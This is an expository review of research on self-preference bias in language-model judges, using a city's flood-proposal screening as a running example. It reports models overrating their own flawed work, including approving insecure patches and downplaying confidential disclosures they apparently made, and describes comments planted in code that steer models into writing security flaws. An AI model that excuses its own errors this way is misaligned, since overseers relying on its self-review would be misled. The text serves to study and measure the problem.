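The match is weakest for the news summaries, where GPT-4's proxies included the newer models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. A proxy's summary may have been better than GPT-4's even when both were worse than the rival's. GPT-4's surplus of −22.8 points is therefore poor evidence that it is biased against its own writing.

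In the worked example, 0.40 is still the share of the model's bad proposals that the city can expect to get past the model's own screen. The surplus of 0.07 matters for choosing a remedy. Hiding who wrote each proposal could remove at most that 0.07, because the other 0.33 does not depend on authorship. To reduce the 0.33, the city needs a reviewer that is better at judging the same questions.

### Whether a good answerer is a good judge

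That explanation implies that a judge marks answers more accurately when it can answer the question itself. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges and 21 tasks. Each judge answered the questions, then marked answers by three generally weaker models as correct or incorrect. No judge marked its own work, so self-preference could not affect the results.

Judges appear to mark answers much better on questions they answered correctly themselves. Lin and colleagues measured the marking with the F1 score, which combines the share of "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers the judge recognised. On a hard multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 on the questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the others. All 11 judges scored higher on the questions they had answered correctly, on each of the three datasets the paper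 reports in detail.

But weaker models usually also fail the questions that a strong judge gets wrong, so most of the answers it marks on those questions are wrong. Each judge also marked answers as correct too often, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points depending on the judge. These two facts can produce a large gap without any difference in skill. A judge that marked every answer as correct would get an F1 score of 89 where 80% of the answers were right, and 33 where only 20% were.

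Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures the link between two things after removing the influence of a third. Let G record whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict on the other model's answer was right, and A whether that answer was correct. Then

r(G,J|A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. If answering and judging correlate at 0.5, but each also correlates at 0.6 with the correctness of the answer under review, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22.

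The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never reached 0.5. Being able to answer a question helps a judge, but much less than the raw scores suggest. Strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B often accepted another model's wrong answer even on multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly. Similarly, a model that knows the right price of a pump may pass a flood proposal with the wrong price.

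These results are compatible with the high correlations that Chen and colleagues found. Models that answer well also tend to judge well, but a model's success on a particular question is only a weak sign that its verdict on that question is right. A city can reasonably start its search for a judge among the models that answer best, but it still has to test their judging separately.

The link became stronger when Lin and colleagues showed the judge its own earlier answer as a reference, with the partial correlation rising by 0.35 on average. The judge was then mostly checking whether the other answer agreed with its own. On the hard multiple-choice test, the reference improved marking only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. A judge with a wrong reference can reject a right answer because the two disagree. The method offers little to a model that reviews its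 own proposals, since its own answer is already what it is reviewing.

### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

A model reviewing its own work may have to decide whether to accept a correction, as well as choose between finished answers. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether a model that wrote an answer resists good corrections to it more than a model that didn't write it.

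The researchers used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a given word. A model wrote a draft that broke at least one instruction. The researchers then found an edit that, according to the program, fixed a fault without creating another. The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, and a model from a different family decided in a fresh context. Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit.

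Across 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and outside reviewers rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the data are compatible with no difference. An earlier trial with 27 drafts found identical rates. Guey and Bougault conclude that self-preference is "weak or absent" here, but caution that the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 points.

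They acknowledge that the outsiders differed greatly in strictness, which weakens their design. Authors from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of edits, while outsiders rejected between 9% and 44%, depending on whose drafts they saw. The gap for any one family therefore reflects which outsider reviewed its drafts. A better comparison would also have given each draft to a fresh copy of its author, to isolate the effect of the conversation.

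Of 39 cases in which an author rejected a good edit, GPT-4o-mini classified 38 as complaints about a flaw in the edit and one as a plain preference for the original. One author objected that adding a required name spoiled a limerick's rhyme, a flaw the program could not have detected. However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision.

The result is encouraging for simple corrections. If an engineer points out that a flood proposal exceeds the stated budget, the result gives no sign that the model that wrote it would resist the correction more than another model would. But the instruction tested was to use capitals, which leaves nothing to dispute. Guey and Bougault did not test whether a model would as readily accept a more fundamental correction, such as being told that its whole plan for the levee is a mistake.

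### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure the bias without an answer key. If two responses are equally good, a judge's consistent preference for its own must come from something other than quality.

Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the responses of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests from 0 to 10. The researchers treated responses as equally good if their average scores differed by 0.25 or less. Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with equally good ones, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. They subtracted a baseline from this count, namely how often the same judge consistently chose a response picked in advance from a pair that two other models had written.

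Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, nine significantly favoured others' responses, and three showed no significant bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Three DeepSeek models had biases of about 23, 2 and −10 points, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

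Yang and colleagues also found that more capable models were not generally fairer. This agrees with the surplus that Roytburg and colleagues found in some of their strongest judges. However, the negative scores show that greater ability does not automatically lead to self-preference.

These numbers depend on whether the paired responses really were equal in quality. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66). Three human experts grouped 1,000 responses by quality, in a sample that deliberately included many close cases, and their groupings matched the automatic ones in about 80% of pairs. If GPT-5 and Gemini both overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses, Claude may have been right to vote against those responses.

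The baseline also does less than Yang and colleagues claim. Subtracting it corrects for judges that change their vote with the order of the responses, but it does not remove a general preference for a style or length, although they intend it to. Either response in a baseline pair can be the one picked in advance, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. Subtracting it therefore does not distinguish a judge that favours its own work from one that prefers bullet points and happens to write them.

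To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues asked the judge which response was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and used the majority result instead of a single overall verdict. This was meant to stop one attractive feature from influencing the whole judgment. Among models with a large bias, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, which would reduce a 20-point bias to about 14 points. The method is easy to try because it needs only a new prompt, but most of the bias remains.

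### Proposals with no known right answer

If residents add proposals to the flood ballot, the city can calculate how often the model prefers its own proposals, but not Acc, ILSP or LSP, because those require a verdict on which proposal is better, and the city wanted the model to provide that verdict.

Chen and colleagues expect the patterns from checkable tasks to carry over to open-ended ones, because both depend on the same training. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. In Roytburg and colleagues' results, the control removed nearly all of the effect on mathematics, but only about 79% of it on following instructions and 68% on truthfulness. This could mean that self-preference is stronger where answers are a matter of judgment. It could also reflect less accurate labels, because a panel of three models decided which response was better on those tasks. If the panel wrongly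 preferred the other response, a model's correct vote for its own answer would be counted as harmful.

Part of a proposal can still be checked. Chen and colleagues point out that even a persuasive essay contains factual claims, and a plan for a levee contains costs, distances and rainfall figures. An official could put the same costing error into ten of the model's proposals and ten by another model, then count how many errors the model catches in each set. If it catches eight in the other model's proposals and four in its own, it is probably a poor choice to check its own costs. The test would not measure whether it also overrates its own ideas.

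The city could apply the swap to the ideas themselves. A panel of residents and engineers would match each of the model's proposals with one of similar quality by another model, without knowing who wrote them. The model would then compare each of the two with the same proposal from a resident. If it prefers its own 70% of the time and the matched proposal 66% of the time, the difference is only four percentage points, so its authorship explains little of the preference. The model may still be undervaluing what residents write, perhaps because it prefers the style of machine-written text. The test also can't detect whether both matched proposals are bad, since it measures only whether the model treats them alike.

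## How models respond to the style and wording of their own text

If the city removes every author's name from the flood proposals, a model may still favour the ones it wrote. The cause must then lie in the text, and researchers have proposed two explanations. One is recognition, meaning that the model recognises its own writing and favours it for that reason. The other is familiarity, meaning that the model favours any text it can predict easily, which usually includes its own text more than anyone else's.

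If the model wrote all 40 proposals, recognition would help them all about equally, but familiarity would still favour conventional proposals, such as raising the levee, over unusual ones.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

The recognition explanation comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who tested models on summaries of 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. In separate prompts, they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 which summary in each pair the model preferred and which it had written. "Recognition" here means only accuracy in identifying authorship, and the researchers do not claim that a model has any concept of itself.

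GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, while the other two models were close to chance. All three were best at distinguishing their own summaries from human ones. GPT-4 did much worse when given one summary at a time, because it labeled nearly every summary, including its own, as written by another source.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how well models recognize their own text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models and found that accuracy depends heavily on the set-up. Models generally did better when comparing two texts than when judging one, and their accuracy also varied between summaries, conversation and code.

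They also found that models tend to claim whichever text they think is better. A strong model can therefore seem good at recognising its own work when the rival is weak, and can fall below chance when the rival is stronger. This doesn't explain all of the results, because when St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against a rival of equal ability, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance in the paired comparisons, 17 of them clearly. Some models do seem to recognise their own text, but a model's claim to have written a text may partly reflect a judgment that the text is better. That makes it harder to show that recognition causes the preference.

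### Training a model to recognise itself

Panickssery and colleagues tested for a causal link by changing the models' ability to recognise their own text and checking whether the models' preferences changed too. They did this through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a task. They trained some versions on 500 articles to identify their own summaries, and others on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary.

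The table gives results for GPT-3.5 on the CNN/DailyMail articles. Each score is the average probability that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no tendency either way.

| Fine-tuning task | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Pick its own summary (trained on XSUM) | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Pick its own summary (trained on CNN/DailyMail) | 0.959 | 0.970 |
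| Pick the more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. The results for Llama 2 are less clear. The paper's text reports accuracy above 90% for both models after training on 500 examples, but its results table gives Llama 2 recognition scores between 0.454 and 0.793.

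Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one thing and then saw self-preference increase. They also checked whether the training had improved the models' summaries. Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before the training, so better writing doesn't explain the increase.

But fine-tuning can change more than the ability it targets. The two questions had nearly the same wording and the same possible answers, "1" and "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may do so on either question. If its own summaries are usually shorter, it will then score low on both, as GPT-3.5 did. The straight line shows that the two scores rise together, but a shared habit could produce it even if recognition doesn't cause the preference. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal explanation but don't fully confirm it.

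St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, then had it rank many models' answers to 805 everyday instructions. Qwen's answers rose by an average of 1.14 places in GPT-OSS 20B's rankings. When they trained Qwen to identify text by GPT-OSS 120B as its own, GPT-OSS 120B's answers rose by 0.33 places in Qwen's rankings.

This is the best evidence for recognition, because the preference followed whatever the model had learned to call its own. The training rewarded only the choice of text, so it probably did little to make the other model's wording more predictable, although the researchers did not measure this. The training may still have taught the model a general habit of picking Qwen's style. Standard training on a model's own text strengthened self-preference in two models, but Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training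 conditions.

### Predictable text

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is how unpredictable a model finds a text: if it gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if it gave every token one in 20, the perplexity is 20. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

After "The city should raise the", a model will probably rate "levee" as far more likely than "allotments". A proposal to raise the allotments therefore has a higher perplexity, even if it is written just as clearly.

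A model's own text tends to be predictable to it because it built that text from tokens it found probable. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured a related quantity, entropy, which is a model's uncertainty about each token before seeing it. The paper reports that each of five models had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. In models with about 70 billion, the reduction was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, equivalent to choosing among 10% to 33% fewer equally likely tokens. If familiarity causes self-preference, larger models may be more prone to it.

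Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' judgments with people's on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' replies to a request and vote for the better one. They measured bias as how often a judge model agrees with the human vote when people preferred the judge's own reply, minus how often it agrees when they preferred the other reply.

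GPT-4 chose the same reply as people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred GPT-4's reply, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other reply. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one directly, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, but GPT-4 chose its own.

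Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity. Most of the judges chose the more predictable reply more often, and four of the six open models showed a stronger preference for it than people did. Predictable text may simply be better, for instance if it contains fewer mistakes, but the comparison with people suggests that these four models gave predictability too much weight.

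The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so their explanation is untested on the model with the largest bias. They found that newer Llama models also responded more strongly to perplexity than people did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' own replies, so this result concerns predictable text in general rather than their own replies.

### Separating recognition from familiarity

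The recognition and familiarity explanations make different predictions about texts that the judge finds equally predictable. The judge should still favour the text it wrote if recognition matters, but authorship should make no difference if only familiarity does.

Wataoka and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs that included the judge's own reply with pairs that did not, at similar differences in perplexity. Four of the six open models chose a reply about equally often whether or not they had written it, which supports the familiarity explanation. However, only two of those four, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, had shown a marked self-preference. The other two had little self-preference to explain.

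Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) got a different result in a newer test, reported in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had judges decide whether an output met each item on a list of requirements. For requirements that the output had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own output by the rate at which it wrongly passed output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

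Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for computer code, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple written instructions. The 95% confidence intervals exclude 1 for the code (1.10 to 2.61) and, narrowly, for the medical conversations (1.01 to 1.06). If only familiarity mattered, the ratios would be about 1, so something else appears to contribute, at least for code. But outputs within one quarter can still differ in perplexity, and the results for less predictable outputs are too imprecise to help.

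Pombal and colleagues also separated the outputs that a judge recognised as its own from those it did not. For code, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge recognised its output and 0.72 when it did not. This difference may not be due to recognition, because models tend to claim work that they think is good. Overlooking a bug could lead a judge both to pass the code and to claim to have written it.

This analysis covered nine models with openly available weights. It did not include GPT-5, which had by far the highest ratio for code in the main experiment. Similarly, the test in the earlier work did not include GPT-4, the judge that had shown the most bias there.

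*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in blind review after accounting for the quality of the chosen texts and the strictness of each judge. Neither recognition nor familiarity explains this result well, but it agrees with the earlier finding that much apparent self-preference reflects uncertainty about which answer is better. Recognition and familiarity may therefore each matter for some models and tasks, and neither should be assumed for an untested model.

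### Rewording options to hide the author

If a model favours its own text because of its wording, changing the wording should reduce that preference. Researchers call this authorship obfuscation. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested it on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a reason, then judged its own answer against another model's. To disguise the judge's own answer, a separate model replaced two words in it with synonyms.

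This small change made judges more likely to reject their own wrong answers. The paper gives exact figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Correctly rejected its own wrong answer: before | After | Recognised its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
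| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng checked whether the synonyms helped only by making the answers worse. They had 30 people compare 500 answers before and after the change, and those people saw no difference in quality. The same changes also affected judges much less when they compared two other models' answers.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms work by making the judge's own answer harder to recognise. Their figures only partly support this, because Mistral improved the most even though it hardly ever recognised its own answers to begin with. Replacing a model's chosen words also makes its text less predictable to it, so a preference for familiar text would also explain the improvement.

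After the change, three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The change can also make a judge reject its own correct answer. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. The drop is discouraging because DeepSeek-V3 was one of the stronger judges and strongly tended to prefer its own wrong answers.

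Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge rewrite its rival's answer in its own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both recognition and harmful self-preference increased. They suggest that, with no difference in style left, the judge chose the answer it agreed with.

One experiment separated style from opinion by showing each judge the rival's correct option with an explanation the judge had written, and the judge's own wrong option with the rival's explanation. This swap made the three stronger judges more likely to choose the correct option, while the two weaker ones tended to follow the rival's explanation. Style therefore influences strong judges, but hiding it does not correct their mistaken beliefs.

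### Changing the judge's internal activations

Another remedy is to change the judging model instead of the text. As a model processes text, each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to find a pattern in these activations that corresponds to self-preference and then cancel it.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and had it compare its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. A panel of three other models decided which summary was better. In one version of the method, the researchers averaged the judge's activations over cases where it had chosen fairly, then subtracted the average over cases where it had wrongly chosen its own summary. This gave them a "steering vector", a list of numbers that they added to the activations while the model judged new pairs. In another version,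 they found the vector by repeatedly adjusting it to make the desired verdict more probable.

The table shows the share of the judge's original votes that each method reversed in blind review, and includes further training on the panel's verdicts for comparison. A good method would reverse all the votes in the first column of figures and none in the other two.

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Correct votes for the rival | Correct votes for itself |
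|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector from averages | 97% | 23% | 87% |
| Steering vector from adjustment | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Further training | 49% | 8% | 11% |

Steering reversed nearly all of the undeserved votes, but it also reversed many correct ones. The judge in the earlier worked example voted correctly on 78 of 100 questions, with 54 correct votes for itself and 24 for the rival. It also cast 16 undeserved votes for itself. At the rates in the table, the adjusted vector would fix about 16 verdicts and spoil about 37, making the judge worse overall even though it would almost eliminate harmful self-preference. Further training would fix about eight and spoil about eight. These estimates exclude the judge's six undeserved votes for the rival, for which the table has no figures.

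Even the 97% may overstate the benefit, because some of the votes that steering "corrected" may have been right. People who checked the panel's verdicts agreed with 80.2% of them overall, but with only 43.8% of those in which the panel had found Llama's vote for itself undeserved. In the rest of these cases, people apparently didn't share the panel's view that GPT-3.5's summary was better.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a written warning about self-preference, but it corrected none of the undeserved votes. A city that uses a commercial chatbot would have few alternatives to such a warning, because steering requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary chat services don't give users.

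### Style in the flood proposals

Suppose residents add 20 proposals to the model's 40, and the official removes all the names before the model screens them. The model's proposals may still have neat headings and phrases such as "nature-based solutions", while a resident writes that the drain by the school backs up before the river is high. The model can recognise its own style or find it more predictable. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested models on medical answers, suggests that removing names would achieve little. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the models' identities reduced this bias by only about 8%.

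The official might therefore ask the model to rewrite all 60 proposals in one style. If the same model then screens them, the wording of every proposal will be familiar to it, which should reduce the advantage that its own proposals get from their style. But the ideas in its proposals will still match the model's own judgments, and Mahbub and Feng found that self-preference grew when judges rewrote their rivals' answers. Their experiment used questions with known answers, so the effect on policy proposals could be different. If the model scores proposals one at a time, the familiar wording might also lead it to score them all too high.

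Rewriting can also remove useful information. The resident's remark about the drain might become "improve drainage near educational facilities", which omits that the street floods before the river rises. An engineer could tell from that detail that a higher levee wouldn't solve the problem. The resident should at least be able to check the new version before the model screens it.

Having a different model rewrite the proposals would avoid putting them all in the screener's style, but it would not make an unusual idea more predictable. A proposal to buy out the lowest street may be hard for a model to predict however it is worded, so the city needs to check more than the wording. An editor could reword a sample of proposals without changing their content, and the official could have the model score both versions. If the scores change a lot, the model is responding to style. Even if they stay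 the same, the model may still be marking down proposals because the ideas are unfamiliar.

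## How knowing or inferring authorship changes a verdict

Rewording a proposal changes the text the model judges. Researchers can instead keep the text the same and change only the signs of who wrote it. If the score then changes, neither the proposal's quality nor its style is enough to explain the difference.

The official can tell the model who wrote a proposal, with a label such as "you wrote this", or the model can infer it from the conversation. If the official asks for 40 flood proposals and then types "now pick the best five", the model can infer that it wrote the proposals because they appear in its earlier reply.

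### Rating work in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate the same work as more correct or less risky when the prompt implies that the model produced it. The models rated work in three formats:

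- Same turn: the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.
- Later turn: the work appears in an earlier reply by the model, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Fresh context: a new conversation starts, and the user's message contains the work with no sign that the model produced it.

The researchers also varied who had actually produced the work. They could insert another model's text among the judge's earlier replies, so that the conversation falsely implied the judge had written it.

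In one test, the models wrote patches (small code changes) for real software bugs. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be likely. Each model then rated how correct its own patches were, and automated tests determined which ones were correct.

The ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. In 100 pairs, each with one working and one failing patch, the ratings would put about one pair in the wrong order in a fresh context and about 11 in the same turn.

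The AUROC fell because the ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. An equal rise for every patch would not have changed it. In the flood ballot, even if the model wrote all 40 proposals, asking for the best five in the same chat could likewise raise its assessment of the bad ones more than the good ones.

In another test, the researchers planted comments in program files that looked like notes from the program's maintainers and led models to write code with security flaws. They kept only the patches that contained a flaw and asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, approval became five times as likely when the conversation implied that the model had written the patch. A fivefold rise could be from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, so a developer cannot tell from the ratio alone how many unsafe patches would get through.

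In a simulated office, models could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation implied that it had made the disclosure itself. Reversals in the opposite direction occurred a fifth to a tenth as often.

Khullar and colleagues found that when a judge rated code in a follow-up question rather than a new conversation, the rise in ratings was largest if the judge had written the patch itself. The rise often vanished if the earlier reply contained another model's patch. A follow-up question may sound less strict than a request in a new conversation, but that can't be the whole cause, because it would raise ratings equally in both cases. The judge may also need to recognise the text, for instance from its style, but the experiments did not establish how that would work.

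The pattern is less consistent outside code. Ratings also shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios that the judges had not produced. For essays about moral dilemmas, which the judges had not written either, seven of the ten models in the results table were harsher when the conversation implied that they were the author. However, the paper's text describes shifts in the model's own favour as more common.

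The bias showed no consistent change when the researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating unsafe code. They acknowledge that their datasets and prompts were simple, and that they did not test long sessions with many turns. The same-turn figures may understate the effect, because the work in that format came from runs in which nobody had asked the model for a rating.

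### Stating who wrote it

Explicit authorship labels had much less effect in the same experiments. The researchers showed each model an unsafe patch in a fresh context and told it that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions.

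*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, a paper from August 2026, seems to contradict this. It tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To keep writing style out of the experiment, the researchers had each model pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

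The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally in blind review. They then showed the judge every selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half of the labels were false. Scores were 0.43 points higher on average when a selection was labeled as the judge's own. The selection's actual source had no significant effect.

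All ten judges gave higher scores to "their own" selections than to "another" model's, but they differed in how they got there. The table shows how far four of them moved from their blind scores:

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

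Six judges followed the same pattern as Gemini and Qwen, giving a bonus for one label and a penalty for the other. Claude gave only the bonus, and GPT-5.5 gave only the penalty. An official who truthfully labels some flood proposals as another model's work could therefore lower their scores without raising those of other proposals.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which resemble flood proposals more than story elements do. A separate model first rewrote them all in one style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. So a label's effect on a shortlist may depend on which criterion counts most.

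The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and a shift of 0.20 is about 2% of the range on a 1-to-10 scale. The half point that Khullar and colleagues treat as small is 5% of a 0-to-10 scale. The August experiment collected 4,800 labelled ratings of story selections, enough to detect a modest shift, while the March experiments compared a modest shift with the much larger one from implied authorship.

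The experiments also differ in their tasks, models and label wording. Judging a security flaw leaves less room for taste than judging a set of story elements, and the August models are newer. The August paper did not test implied authorship, so it can't show whether newer models share the larger effect.

A verdict can also depend on which model is named as the author. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 short blog posts that the three models had written. Gemini chose its own posts as best 45% of the time without labels, 11% with truthful labels, and 51% when the same posts were labeled as Claude's.

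Gemini was apparently responding to the reputation of the names rather than favouring itself, because the "Claude" label also raised the other judges' scores and the "Gemini" label lowered them. The exact percentages are unreliable with only ten blog titles, but the results show why an experiment with real names can't isolate a preference for one's own work. For the city, hiding the names removes both the effect of reputation and any favouritism based on a judge's own name.

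### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may also miss an error in its own reply that it would correct in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. In one simple example, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. In one version, the user's message also contains the wrong answer, 3. In the other, Tsui inserts the same wrong answer into the model's reply and lets the model continue.

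The size of the blind spot is

Blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in own reply) / (share corrected in user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. That is close to the 64.5% average Tsui found in 14 models without special training in reasoning, on tasks ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics problems.

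Tsui traces the gap to training. The example answers that developers use in post-training are mostly polished, so they rarely show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. In several collections of these answers, the median example contained no words like "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. Training one model further on 5,306 reasoning examples, which do contain such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89% on average, without further training.

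Models trained to reason showed a small gap, and some corrected their own replies more often than users' messages. This is compatible with the lack of benefit from reasoning in the code ratings, because the tasks differ. Tsui measured whether a model corrects a wrong answer as it continues writing, without being asked for a review, while Khullar and colleagues measured how severely a model rates finished work when asked. Training a model to catch mistakes as it writes does not necessarily make it strict when it rates the result.

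The 64.5% also comes from errors that Tsui inserted, so it does not measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. When a user's message contained mistakes that the models had really made, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They could recognise the mistakes they caught but had let them stand, while the rest may be mistakes they could not recognise anywhere. The experiment also cannot separate authorship from position, because text in the model's own reply differs from text in a user's message in both respects. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the text's role in the conversation.

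This fits Guey and Bougault's finding that models accept good edits to their own drafts about as readily as outside reviewers do. An edit already points to the fault, whereas a model that screens its own flood proposals has to find the fault itself.

### Bias that grows over rounds of self-refinement

In self-refinement, a model criticizes and rewrites its own output over several rounds. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with ten rounds of self-refinement on translation, mathematics and a writing task. The researchers measured self-bias as the model's score for its own output minus a score for true quality.

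A human rater scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from the start and 50 from after ten rounds, on a 25-point scale. GPT-4 overrated its own translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end, and Gemini overrated its own by 9.6 and 17.6. The human scores showed no measurable improvement, though the text became more fluent by an automatic measure.

In one case, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave this a score of −11, where 0 is perfect. After two revisions, the translation still said this and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a 0.

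The procedure itself helps to explain the growth. It accepts a revision only if the model scores it higher than the previous version. Write the model's score as q + e, where q is the true quality and e is the error in the score. If a revision has the same quality as the old draft, it can replace it only if

q + e_new > q + e_old

which means that e_new is greater than e_old. So every time the model accepts a revision that is no better, it overrates its work by more than before. This would happen even if the model had no special fondness for its own writing, as long as its scores contained errors.

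Clearing the conversation would not prevent this, because the models in the experiment already saw only the latest draft or criticism at each step. The translations actually improved when the criticism came from a separate program that had access to a correct translation, but a city has no correct flood plan to give such a program.

Bias stopped growing after about five rounds in the largest of three Llama 2 models but kept growing in the two smaller ones. All these models are old, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest. The selection problem remains for any model that uses its own imperfect scores to choose which revision to keep.

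### Why tests on other models' work overrate a self-reviewer

Before relying on a reviewer, a developer would normally test it on a fixed collection of examples with known faults. These examples usually come from other models or from people, so the test can overstate how well the reviewer judges its own work. In the code ratings, the judge's AUROC was 0.99 on another model's patches, even in the same-turn and later-turn formats, but on its own patches it was the 0.89 and 0.92 given earlier. A developer who had tested the judge only on the other model's patches would have expected it to order one pair in 100 wrongly, but it ordered eight or 11 wrongly when rating its own.

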